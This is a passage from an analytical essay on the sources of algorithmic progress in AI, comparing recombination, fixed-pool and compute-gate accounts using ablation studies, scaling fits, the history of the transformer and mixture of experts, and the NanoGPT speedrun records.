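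How soon researchers notice the freeze depends on how many open combinations they have not yet tried. Suppose they can recognise the open ones and test 500 a year. If they had tried only 100 before the freeze, the remaining 949 would last almost two years, even with no new methods. If they had already tried 1,000, they would run out in five weeks. A 21st method would then open about 1,049 more, which would last another two years.

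The result reverses if researchers cannot tell which combinations are open. Only 0.1% of their 500 tests a year would then succeed, or one every two years. New methods would not raise that rate, because they add open and closed combinations in the same proportion as before. Raising G(F) to 1% would bring five successes a year. Compute growth therefore matters most to researchers who search blindly, while those who can predict what will work gain most from new methods.

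The model also holds G(F) constant as n grows, which may be wrong. Suppose instead that the gate applies to each method separately, and that a combination works only if all its methods do. If 10 of the 20 methods work at the frozen scale, they form 1,024 combinations, almost the same number as before. If researchers then found ten more methods and half of them worked at that scale, the number would rise to about 33,000, whereas a constant G(F) would give over a million. If every new method needed more compute than the frozen scale allowed, the number would stay at 1,024 however many methods researchers found.

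In this model, whether a freeze stops progress therefore depends on the size of the backlog, how well researchers can predict what will work, and whether new methods tend to need more compute than old ones. If experiment compute also stopped growing, researchers would find new methods more slowly, so n would grow more slowly.

### What each account predicts

We can't distinguish between the three accounts of ideas by the speed of past progress, but the accounts imply different things about individual methods. Gates are compatible with any of the three, and the last row of the table shows what they would add.

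Some evidence already supports one of the predictions. In small-scale experiments, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the changes leading from an LSTM to a modern transformer had a combined gain of 7.9×, less than the 21.7× obtained by multiplying their separate gains. The improvements overlapped, which could happen whether they came from a fixed pool or from combinations.

| Account | Aggregate growth | Origins of methods | How improvements combine | Effect of scale |
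|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pool | Slows at constant effort; stops if the pool is finite | Methods owe little to one another, and researchers find the easiest first | The pool alone implies no pattern; separate improvements would multiply, and overlapping ones would fall short | None on a method's gain; more compute only pays for more experiments |
| Recombination | Slowing, steady or explosive, depending on how common very good combinations are and how many researchers can test | Most new methods join existing ones | Some combinations far exceed the product of their parts, and many fail | None on a method's gain; more compute lets researchers test more combinations |
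| Adjacent possible | A long slow phase and then an explosion, unless something limits discovery; in the urn model, novelties arrive at a constant or falling rate | Methods form chains, and a few early ones support many later ones | A later method may bring nothing without the earlier one it builds on | None unless large-scale compute is itself one of the steps |
| Compute gates, added to any of the above | Depends partly on compute growth, and slows after a freeze once researchers have used up what is open | Old ideas return when compute allows, and new ones cluster after increases in scale | The best combination changes with scale | Gains grow with compute, and some methods do harm at small scale |

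## Which algorithmic gains grow with scale

If compute gates matter, the gains from important methods should grow with training compute. The most detailed test is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues. They looked for the innovations behind the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for language models up to 2023. To do this, they took a small modern network apart, trained old and new designs at a range of sizes, and calculated how much compute a mistaken rule for using it had wasted. They concluded that most of the gain came from two changes whose benefits depend on scale.

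### Replacing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations, which are experiments in which researchers remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributed. They started with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced its components with older versions one at a time, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token, and 5.3 was the lowest value that all the altered models reached.

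| Component | Purpose | Change | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, position | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | From after each layer to before it | 1.87x |
| Optimizer | Turns prediction errors into changes to the parameters | From SGD to AdamW | 1.67x |
| Positional encoding | Marks each token's place in the text | From sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44x |
| Activation function | Lets the network represent more than straight-line relationships | From GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17x |
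| Normalisation, type | As above | From LayerNorm to RMSNorm | 1.09x |
| Learning-rate schedule | Sets how large the parameter changes are at each stage of training | Three schedules compared | Under 1.05x |

Most of these gains are small. Papers that introduce a method tend to report much larger gains than later studies do. Some components also have benefits the experiment could not measure, such as making large training runs less likely to fail.

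### LSTMs against transformers

Unlike a transformer, an LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a compressed memory forward. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million. They also trained a "Retro" transformer, in which they replaced four modern features with versions close to the original 2017 design. For each design, they took the lowest loss at each level of compute and fitted the curve

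loss − 1.9 = K × C^(−α).

C is training compute and K is a constant. Even a perfect model would have an error of 1.9, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α describes how quickly the rest of the error falls as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the Retro transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

The gain from switching between two designs changes with scale only if their exponents differ. At equal loss, the modern transformer's gain over the LSTM is proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the gain by about 1.9. The table is calculated from the published fits.

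| LSTM's training compute (FLOP) | Transformer's compute for the same loss (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 7x |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.9 × 10¹⁶ | 26x |
| 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 94x |
| 10²² | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ | 340x |

Only the first row lies within the range of the LSTM experiments, but the gap does widen within that range. The first version of the paper reported gains of 6.3x at a loss of 5.3 and 26x at a loss of 4.4.

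The curves for the two transformers are almost parallel, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the refinements made since 2017 as independent of scale. This is a reasonable reading of small experiments, but even the slight difference between the curves' exponents, 0.089 and 0.093, would double the gain if compute grew by seven powers of ten.

Earlier studies disagree about whether a network's design affects the exponent. Hestness and colleagues found no difference between LSTMs and another recurrent design in 2017, and Bansal and colleagues found little difference between transformers and LSTM–transformer hybrids in 2022. But Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs in models of speech.

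### The cost of a mistaken rule

The second scale-dependent change is the switch from Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and data. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain instead of measuring it. They assumed that the Chinchilla study's formula for loss is correct:

loss = 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 + 1.69,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For any compute budget, they used Kaplan's rule to find N and D, put them into the formula, and worked out how little compute would give the same loss with the best possible division.

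With 10²³ FLOP, for example, Kaplan's rule gives a model of about 220 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens. The best division is about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. Training with the best division would match the loss of Kaplan's model with about a seventh of the compute, a gain of about 7x. The gain is only about 1.1x at 10¹⁸ FLOP, 1.2x at 10²⁰ and 3.4x at 10²².

Better data allocation therefore brings almost no gain at one scale and a large gain at another. The size of its historical contribution is less certain, because the calculation assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule exactly until 2022.

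### From 20x to 3,360x

Gundlach and colleagues combined these results, added a 2x estimate from other studies for mixture-of-experts models, and calculated the total gain as frontier training compute grew. In the revised version of the paper, the reconstructed gain reaches 3,360x by 2023. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. Together they contribute about 1,270x. Everything else contributes about 2.7x, roughly the product of 2x for mixture of experts and 1.33x for the refinements to the transformer.

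For models trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain from 2012 to 2023 is only roughly 20x, or 1.3x a year, compared with 2.1x a year at the frontier. Someone who trained only tiny models during those years would have seen very little of the progress that Ho and colleagues measured.

The first version of the paper gave larger totals, 6,930x by 2023 and 21,400x by 2025, and attributed 91% of the 2025 total to the two changes. Forethought and Epoch AI, among others, still quote these figures. The revision widens the gap with Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000x from a factor of about 3.2 to about 6.5. Better data, better ways of dividing text into tokens and many small innovations could explain the gap, or one of the two estimates could be wrong.

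### Growth that depends on the baseline

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the older method used for comparison. Suppose a developer trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year, with more compute but no new ideas. The model's compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM rises every year, by about 63% in the first version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Its gain over a dense transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, stays at 2x, so measured progress is zero.

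Both numbers are correct. The first measures how much worse off the developer would be without transformers, and the second measures whether anything has improved since the developer adopted them. Researchers who want to know how fast ideas are arriving need something closer to the second. If they use the first to estimate the return to research, they will credit this year's researchers with the growing value of an idea from 2017.

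### How far the results can be stretched

The main weakness is that the conclusion extrapolates far beyond the experiments. In the essay for Epoch AI, Ho objects that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the extrapolation reaches 10²³. The exponents might change over that range. If LSTMs stopped improving beyond some size, no amount of compute would let them match a large transformer, and the gain would be infinite.

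Small errors in the exponents also change the estimated total gain substantially. The transformer's exponent differs from the LSTM's by 0.026. If that difference were up to 25% smaller or larger and the fitted line still passed through the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain would range from 485x to 35,860x. If the constant K stayed fixed instead, the range would be 17x to 2.16 million x, but the lines would no longer match the measured losses, so the first range is more informative. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the progress throughout both ranges.

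The LSTMs may have been badly set up, which is a more serious reason to doubt the exponents than random noise. The fits have margins of error of 0.001 or less. Gundlach and colleagues did tune the learning rate separately for each design, and they found that two-layer LSTMs did worse than one-layer ones. They also turned off dropout, a technique against overfitting, and this lowered the loss of one LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. But researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, and nobody has made a similar effort for LSTMs. A better setup might narrow the gap or change its slope.

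The study also leaves out much of what developers did in this period, with no experiments on data and nothing on post-training. There is good evidence that transformers gained on LSTMs as compute grew, but weak evidence for a total of 3,360x, or for any total more precise than "hundreds to tens of thousands".

### The dispute over mixture of experts

Gundlach and colleagues did not train any mixture-of-experts models, because such models are hard to get working at small scale. They based their figure of 2x on studies that mostly found gains of 2x or less, and they assumed that the number of experts stays the same as the model grows. One study reported a gain of 3x but did not find the best use of each compute budget.

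Studies that vary the design of the experts find larger gains. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) fitted a formula in which the advantage over dense models grows with the compute budget and also depends on the size of each expert and the share of experts active for each token. At 10²² FLOP, the formula predicts a gain of more than 7x for a model that activates 3.1% of its experts per token. To test the formula, the paper fitted it only to models with gains below 6x and found that it also predicted larger gains well.

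Forethought cites another study that estimated a gain of 20x at just 10²⁰ FLOP, again rising with compute. The two estimates are far apart, so there is better evidence that the gain grows with compute than for how large it is. According to *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026), the less favourable view of mixture-of-experts models changed in 2024, when researchers began to vary the amount of training data and the size of the experts. Both results are possible in theory. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions in which adding experts mainly shifts the loss curve without changing its slope.

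Much of the disagreement may therefore come from asking different questions. A fixed set of experts could give a constant gain even though developers who redesign the experts at each new scale get a growing one. Redesigning is closer to what developers do. If the gain in 2023 had been 7x instead of 2x, the reconstructed total would rise from 3,360x to about 11,800x, and the scale-dependent share from 88% to 97%. But the recipes that produce such gains date from 2024 and later, after the period Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain.

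### Sorting methods into two kinds

Sanderson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion mainly by reading earlier papers. They called a method compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears at large scale, and compute-independent if its benefit is similar at every scale.

| Method | Estimated training gain | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 20–50x | Dependent |
| Mixture of experts | 7–11x | Dependent |
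| Sparse attention | 4.8–7x | Dependent |
| Multi-query attention | 1x (12x faster text generation) | Dependent |
| Rotary positional encoding | 1.7x | Independent |
| Layer normalisation | 1.67x | Independent |
| FlashAttention | 1x (2–4x faster in practice) | Independent |

On a logarithmic scale, the compute-dependent methods account for 86–89% of the combined training gain, almost the same as the 88% that Gundlach and colleagues reported. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because the two studies classify mixture of experts differently. Many of the estimates also come from the papers that introduced the methods. The 11x estimate for mixture of experts is especially doubtful, because it comes from comparing DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1, which differ in many other ways.

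The experiments accompanying this survey add little. Sanderson and colleagues did not test mixture of experts and used the transformer only as the starting point, so the two methods with the largest estimated gains remained untested. They tested multi-query attention, but it is meant to save memory when a model generates text, and they measured only training. Their two models also differed in size by a factor of about two, a very narrow range for detecting a trend.

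The results for the supposedly compute-independent methods show how unreliable that range is. The gain from layer normalisation was 1.84x in the smaller model and 1.42x in the larger one. The gain from rotary encoding fell from 1.87x to 1.35x, and the gain from a combination of three methods fell from 3.5x to 1.8x. If that decline were real and continued, most of the benefit would disappear well before frontier scale, yet developers of large models still use rotary encoding and close relatives of layer normalisation. Each run lasted only 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of the usual length, so the gains may reflect differences early in training.

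That a method's gains grow with scale does not mean researchers need large-scale compute to discover it. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) summarises the study as showing that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. But by the study's own figures, the two original transformers took only 3.3 × 10¹⁸ and 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's steeper improvement in three days with eight chips of a 2017 design, although they knew what to look for.

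Josephson reports a similar objection from Tom Davidson, who argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of H100 chips. That is a fair point about how these laboratories work, but it does not show that they needed so many chips to learn what they did.

### Gains that may shrink

Some methods may lose their advantage as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten optimizers with AdamW, the standard choice. The best ones, such as Muon, adjust whole matrices of parameters together instead of treating each parameter separately. These optimizers trained models with 0.1 billion parameters up to 1.4 times faster than AdamW did, but models with 1.2 billion parameters only about 1.1 times faster.

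Many earlier papers had claimed a 2x speedup, but Wen and colleagues found that much of it came from a poorly tuned baseline. In one widely used recipe, changing only AdamW's learning rate made training up to twice as fast.

Tuning may explain the decline with size. Wen and colleagues tuned the smaller models thoroughly but extrapolated the settings for the largest. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) used a different rule for adjusting the settings as models grow, and found a steady speedup of about 1.4x from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that another family of optimizers, which use only the direction of each adjustment, not its size, had an advantage in small models that disappeared at 720 million parameters.

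The evidence does not settle whether the matrix-based optimizers lose their advantage as scale increases. It does show that the choice of settings can create or remove an apparent effect of scale, even when researchers compare well-known methods over a tenfold range of sizes. The comparison between LSTMs and transformers covers a similar range, and researchers knew less beforehand about how to tune one of the two architectures.

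### Slow progress in small models

If the largest gains depend on scale, small models should have improved more slowly than large ones. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a post by a co-author of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, estimates from the NanoGPT speedrun that training a model the size of GPT-2 Small became 1.61x more efficient each year between 2019 and 2026. The estimate counts only FLOP savings with the training data unchanged.

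According to the post, the first version of the paper implies almost the same rate, 1.58x a year, for models trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP. But that rate comes from a total gain of 155x since 2012, much of it from the switch to transformers, which happened before the period the speedrun estimate covers. For 2019 to 2023, which both estimates cover, the paper's experiments predict a total gain of 2.85x, while the speedrun rate implies 6.77x. Forethought spreads the same 155x over 2017 to 2025, which gives a doubling every 13 months, or about 1.9x a year. A rate of 1.6x a year is plausible for small models, but the two calculations do little to confirm each other.

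A third estimate separates data from everything else. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained the recipes on the collections, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. Switching from the 2019 collection to the 2025 one gave a 12.0x gain, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one gave 3.7x.

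| Estimate | Scale | Period | Gain per year | Better data included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, revised | Frontier | 2012–2023 | 2.1x | No |
| The same | 10¹⁶ FLOP | 2012–2023 | 1.3x | No |
| The same, first version | 10¹⁸ FLOP | 2012–2023 | 1.58x | No |
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | GPT-2 Small | 2019–2026 | 1.61x | No |
| The same | GPT-2 Small | 2019–2026 | 2.2x | Yes |
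| Patel and Han, recipes only | 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2019–2025 | 1.24x | No |
| Patel and Han, recipes and data together | 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2019–2025 | 1.57x | Yes |

All the small-scale rates are below the usual estimate of about 3x a year for pretraining. This supports the view that part of the measured progress at the frontier came from scaling up, although the estimates also cover different tests and innovations.

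### Is most of the progress in the data?

Beren Millidge had argued, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for everything that compute leaves unexplained. Patel and Han give his claim its best experimental support so far, but only for small models. They suspect that large models benefit less from carefully chosen text because they have the capacity to learn from poor text as well. They also point out that many changes to model design matter because they make very large training runs possible. Such changes would bring little or no gain in their experiment.

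Other evidence suggests that gains from data shrink with scale. When the researcher Andrej Karpathy reproduced GPT-2 with newer text, the smallest version needed about a tenth as many tokens as the original, while the largest needed about a third. Some of that saving came from no longer repeating the same text many times. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* puts the effect of better text alone at 2–4x. Forethought cites a study that found that filtering data helps when compute is scarce, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

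The choice of test also matters. In Patel and Han's experiment, the Pile, a 2020 collection, did much worse than the 2019 collection it followed. The Pile contains scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, which may help little with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. It could have done better than the older collection on a programming test.

Data therefore probably explain most of the recent pretraining gains in small models on general tests, but whether this is true at the frontier is unknown. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han compared are selections from the same archive of web pages, and they describe this kind of improvement as using up a finite stock. That stock is as close to a fixed pool as anything in the history of AI, unless synthetic data can refill it.

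### Reinforcement learning

Nearly all of this evidence concerns pretraining, but much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers use this method to train reasoning models, which work through problems at length. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the arrival of these models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though the models also cost much more to run.

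One reason to expect a gate here is that training has nothing to strengthen if a model never succeeds. If a model solves a type of problem 0.1% of the time and makes 16 attempts, it has a 1.6% chance of at least one success. At a success rate of 10%, the chance is 81%. A larger pretrained model that starts with a higher success rate can therefore learn from problems from which a smaller one learns almost nothing.

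Forethought also reports that small models stop improving at a much lower level than larger models trained for longer. It thinks some dependence on scale is likely but is deeply uncertain. No study has measured how the compute-equivalent gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute. Such a study would be difficult because the result depends on all the earlier stages of training. The main benefit may also be better performance on unfamiliar tasks, which has no agreed measure. In the essay for Epoch AI, Ho cites Khatri and colleagues (2025), who found that better reinforcement learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curve. This is direct evidence that some reinforcement learning methods depend on scale, but not that most do.

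### Do improvements multiply?

The recombination model depends on combinations that are worth more than their parts. The simplest alternative is that each method has a fixed multiplier, whatever else is in use. If that were true, the changes from the LSTM to the modern transformer would have produced a combined gain of 21.7x, but the actual gain was 7.9x. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from the four refinements made since 2017, which together produced a gain of 1.33x instead of the predicted 3.55x.

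This counts against models in which gains compound freely, but it does not mean that the refinements duplicate one another, because Gundlach and colleagues measured the separate gains by replacing parts of a finished modern model. Suppose two parts are useless alone but bring a gain of 3x together. Replacing either one loses the whole 3x, so multiplying the two measurements gives 9x. If the two parts did the same job, replacing one would lose nothing, and multiplying would underestimate their combined gain.

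A prediction that is too high therefore suggests that the parts depend on one another. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in the Model T. On this reading, the result better fits the idea that methods build on one another than the idea that each is a separate discovery.

The size of the effect is doubtful because the 1.33x comes from curves fitted across many model sizes, whereas the separate gains come from individual training runs. When Gundlach and colleagues also measured the combined gain from individual runs, it was 2.7x, much closer to the predicted 3.55x.

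Sanderson and colleagues added layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention to a simple model at two sizes, first separately and then together. The combined gain was 3.48x in the smaller model and 1.80x in the larger one, slightly below the 3.65x and 1.92x expected from multiplying the separate gains. The three methods hardly affected one another.

Patel and Han also describe gains from data and from model recipes as mostly independent, because adding the two effects explains 88% of the variation in test scores. Yet the separate compute gains of 12.0x and 3.7x multiply to about 44x, while the combined gain of 1.57x a year amounts to only about 15x over six years. The two findings are compatible because gains that add up in test scores multiply in compute only if every doubling of compute adds the same number of points.

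None of these experiments found a combination whose gain clearly exceeded the product of the individual gains measured from the old starting point. Such a combination would be the strongest sign of productive recombination. Gundlach and colleagues could look for one by adding each of the four refinements separately to the 2017 design. If the refinements depend on one another, most of them should improve that design less than they improve a modern transformer.

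## How far AI methods are built from earlier ones

Researchers usually state in their papers which earlier ideas they used, so we can also compare the accounts by tracing the history of individual methods. If ideas come from recombination, important methods should consist largely of existing parts and appear soon after the last part becomes available. A long delay suggests that something else, such as compute, held the method back.

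### The parts of the transformer

The transformer is the natural test case because it brought one of the largest measured gains in language modelling. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues took several of its main parts from earlier work (*Attention Is All You Need*, 2017).

| Part | Date | Original purpose | What it built on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | September 2014 | Translating long sentences with recurrent networks | Encoder–decoder networks |
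| Adam optimizer | December 2014 | Training many kinds of model | AdaGrad (2011) and RMSProp (2012) |
| Residual connections | December 2015 | Training very deep image-recognition networks | Earlier shortcut connections |
| Layer normalisation | July 2016 | Training recurrent networks | Batch normalisation (2015) |

Neural translation systems of 2014 typically had an encoder, which compressed a sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, and a decoder, which turned that list into a translation. They translated long sentences poorly. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, instead kept a list of numbers for every word and had the decoder give the most weight to the words most relevant to its next output, a method now called attention. For models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, this raised the BLEU score, which measures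 overlap with human translations, from 17.8 to 26.8. Attention fits the idea of the adjacent possible because it solved a problem that the encoder–decoder design had created. Without that design, researchers would have had less reason to look for it.

A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer only has to learn a correction. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) tested the idea on networks with 18 and 34 layers.

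| | Error with 18 layers | Error with 34 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Without residual connections | 27.94% | 28.54% |
| With residual connections | 27.88% | 25.03% |

More layers alone made the network slightly worse, and residual connections alone made almost no difference to the smaller network. Together they cut the error by 2.9 percentage points. Gundlach and colleagues found no combination in their ablations that was worth clearly more than its separate parts. But the 34-layer network also takes twice as much calculation per image, so the same result is evidence that residual connections become more useful with scale. Recombination and compute gates can both affect a single method.

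Layer normalisation had a less direct route into the transformer. Batch normalisation stabilises each neuron's input by comparing it across a batch of examples, which is awkward in recurrent networks because sentences vary in length. *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) "transposed" the method, making the comparison across all the neurons in a layer for one example at a time. *On the Origin of Deep Learning*, a history of the field from February 2017, described it as less influential than batch normalisation. Four months later it was part of the transformer, which had no recurrent network. Like the engine block in Kauffman's example, it had a use its makers had not designed it for.

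Kingma and Ba (2014) designed Adam to combine the strengths of AdaGrad, which works well when many parameters rarely receive a signal, and RMSProp, which works well when conditions change during training. They also added a correction for the start of training. Leaving it out could make training unstable in their experiments.

### What was new

Vaswani and colleagues also borrowed dropout, a method of splitting words into fragments, and the encoder–decoder structure. Other researchers had already used self-attention, in which a model relates each word of a text to the others, but mostly alongside recurrent networks.

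The main change in the Transformer was to remove the recurrent network. A recurrent layer processes a text of 1,000 tokens in 1,000 successive steps, while a self-attention layer processes all the positions at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. Without the recurrent network, the model had no information about word order, so Vaswani and colleagues added a code for each position. Jones's model allows for an advance made by leaving something out, because a recipe can include or omit each ingredient, but Weitzman's does not, because its researchers only join ideas together.

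Vaswani and colleagues also changed attention. They scaled down the numbers it compares, to keep training stable, and ran several smaller attention operations ("heads") side by side. Using a single head lowered the BLEU score by 0.9, while removing dropout, a borrowed part, lowered it by 1.2. Replacing their position codes with learned ones made almost no difference. We cannot rank all the parts from these tests, because every test kept residual connections, layer normalisation and Adam.

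The transformer appeared 11 months after layer normalisation, the newest of the four parts in the table. A lack of compute probably explains little of that delay, since training the larger version took 3.5 days on eight chips and used less than a third of the compute of the best earlier English–German translation system, whose score it beat by 2 points.

This history fits recombination well, but it does not rule out a fixed pool. Almost every invention builds on earlier ones, as the patents Jones discusses do, and people study the transformer because it succeeded. Nobody knows how many other combinations of the same parts researchers tried and abandoned in those 11 months.

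### Why mixture of experts took so long

Mixture of experts took much longer to reach large language models. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) presented it as a link between two existing approaches, modular networks and competitive learning, and used it to tell vowels apart. *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* (Nowlan and Hinton) found that it generalised better than a single network in another early test on vowels, so the idea brought some benefit even at tiny scale.

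The main benefit today is different: a model can add experts without a matching increase in calculation. Early versions generally blended the outputs of all the experts, so adding experts also added calculation. *Learning Factored Representations in a Deep Mixture of Experts* (2013) moved the experts inside a deeper network but still ran all of them. Its conclusion called choosing only the top few a necessary next step and cited an earlier method that already did so for a single layer.

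Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, took that step at large scale. They blamed the delay on several obstacles:

- Chips are much faster at arithmetic than at switching between different parts of a program.
- Each expert sees only a fraction of a batch, and chips process small batches inefficiently.
- Sending data between chips is slow compared with calculating on them.
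- The component that assigns inputs tends to pick the same few experts, which then learn faster and receive even more of the inputs.
- Earlier studies used at most 600,000 images, too few to make good use of so many parameters.

Splitting a batch among many experts leaves each with few examples. If a batch contains 1,024 examples and each goes to 4 of 256 experts, an expert receives only about 16. Shazeer and colleagues pooled the batches from all their chips, so with 16 chips each expert would receive about 256. This required both many chips and a method for sharing the experts among them. To make the use of experts more even, they also added a penalty to the training objective, which took an idea but very little compute.

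They placed the experts between two LSTM layers and trained the network on 829 million words. With 4,096 experts, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 24% lower than that of ordinary networks using about as much computation per word. After the same number of passes through the data, a low-compute version with 4.3 billion parameters slightly outperformed the best published model while using 6% as much computation per word. It trained in 15 hours on 16 chips, which at the reported speed is about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

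This is far below the 10²³ FLOP above which Sanderson and colleagues judge mixture of experts most useful, so researchers could demonstrate a large benefit with modest compute. The comparison is with LSTMs, though, and the method might not have helped a transformer of that size as much.

Even that much compute was not available in 1991. A fast workstation of the time, running 100 million operations a second, would have taken about 200 years to train the low-compute version. By the end of 2013, however, the K40 chips that Shazeer and colleagues used were on sale and their text collection was public. The remaining three years look more like a wait for methods of routing and balancing, or for someone with enough chips to try them together.

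Five months after this work, Noam Shazeer also co-authored the transformer paper, which listed the mixture-of-experts system among its competitors. Combining the two designs would have been an obvious next step, but there was another delay. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (Fedus, Dean and Zoph, 2022) describes follow-up research as relatively dormant while the field concentrated on the transformer. It dates the revival to *GShard* (2020) and *Switch Transformers* (Fedus and Zoph, 2021), which both replaced layers of a transformer with experts. *Switch Transformers* also simplified the routing and introduced ways to make training more stable.

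As models grew, the combination probably became more attractive, because the largest networks no longer fitted into one chip's memory and experts are easy to place on different chips. Still, the main ingredients were public in 2017, and at least one researcher knew both very well. A three-year delay in combining them fits Weitzman's model, which limits how many ideas people can work on, better than Jones's, which has no such delay.

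A lack of compute and a lack of ideas therefore both delayed mixture of experts, but mostly at different times. Too little compute and data better explains the delay before about 2013, and missing methods better explain it from then until 2017. After 2017, the delay came at least partly from researchers choosing to work on something else.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

These histories cover two famous methods. The NanoGPT speedrun has a complete list of successful improvements to one small training run. Contestants train a model with 124 million parameters to a fixed loss on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

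In April 2026, a researcher at METR classified all 77 records with the help of an AI coding tool, using the code changes and the contributors' descriptions. The table shows where the ideas came from.

| Origin | Definition | Example | Combined speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported | Applies a technique directly from a paper or library | The FlashAttention 3 library | 6.7x |
| Adapted | Changes existing work significantly | Skip connections in the pattern of the U-Net design | 3.0x |
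| Invented | The core idea originated in the speedrun | The Muon optimizer | 1.6x |

On a logarithmic scale, imported ideas account for 55% of the total and invented ones for 14%. Only one of the first 20 records, Muon, was an invention, compared with a third of the later records.

The same researcher rated how hard each idea was to think of. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as upgrading a library or changing a setting, produced about 21x of the 31x, and deeper ideas multiplied that by about 1.5. Muon was the most notable exception, because developers later used it in large models such as Kimi K2.

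Contestants set the 77 records by keeping the best training recipe and changing one part of it, so each record built on the last. If every attempt had instead been an independent draw of a complete recipe, as in Kortum's model, 77 records would have taken about 10³³ attempts.

That is enough to reject a single pool of complete recipes, but not a separate pool for each part. If the recipe has 20 parts that people can improve independently, such as the optimizer and the attention method, then about 26 ideas for each part, or some 500 in all, would produce 77 records on average. Many small pools whose gains multiply could therefore explain the list without any productive recombination.

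### Running out of imports, or building on earlier records?

The share of inventions may have risen because contestants used up the ideas they could import, which would fit a fixed pool. It may instead have risen because the early records supplied ingredients for the later inventions, as the recombination and adjacent-possible models predict.

There is good evidence that the contestants ran out of existing techniques that were easy to borrow. METR describes the early phase as mostly catching up with frontier research, through techniques such as rotary positional encoding that were well known before the contest began. Adding the same technique again brings no further gain. The inventions that followed brought smaller gains on average. About 20 records came from inventions and together brought a 1.6x improvement, or 2.4% each, while the other 57 records averaged about 5.4%.

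It is harder to tell whether early records made later inventions possible, because the classification covers where an idea came from but not which earlier records it needed. Its categories also don't match the distinction between invention and recombination. METR counts record 62 as an invention, but it plainly combined old parts from outside the contest, joining a 2017 method for representing words with ideas from DeepSeek's Engram design. Record 58, a new form of attention, had no clear precedent.

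The code is public, so researchers could test this directly by inserting each later invention into an early version of the program. If an invention brought the same gain there, it did not depend on the records in between. If many inventions worked only in the later versions, that would be strong evidence that improvements make further ones possible.

The contest is an imperfect model of a small compute freeze because its hardware was fixed but its ideas came from a field whose compute was growing fast. Record 12, for example, gained 30% by adopting FlexAttention, a newly released software library. All the records together amount to about 6.5x a year, and the inventions alone to about 1.3x. The higher rate depends on outside research and on a backlog that contestants could use only once. The lower rate may understate what an isolated group could do, because people have little reason to invent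 when they can import ideas.

The list also leaves out failed attempts, so it can't show whether later inventions took more work than earlier ones, as the fixed-pool model predicts.

### Counting combinations in AI papers

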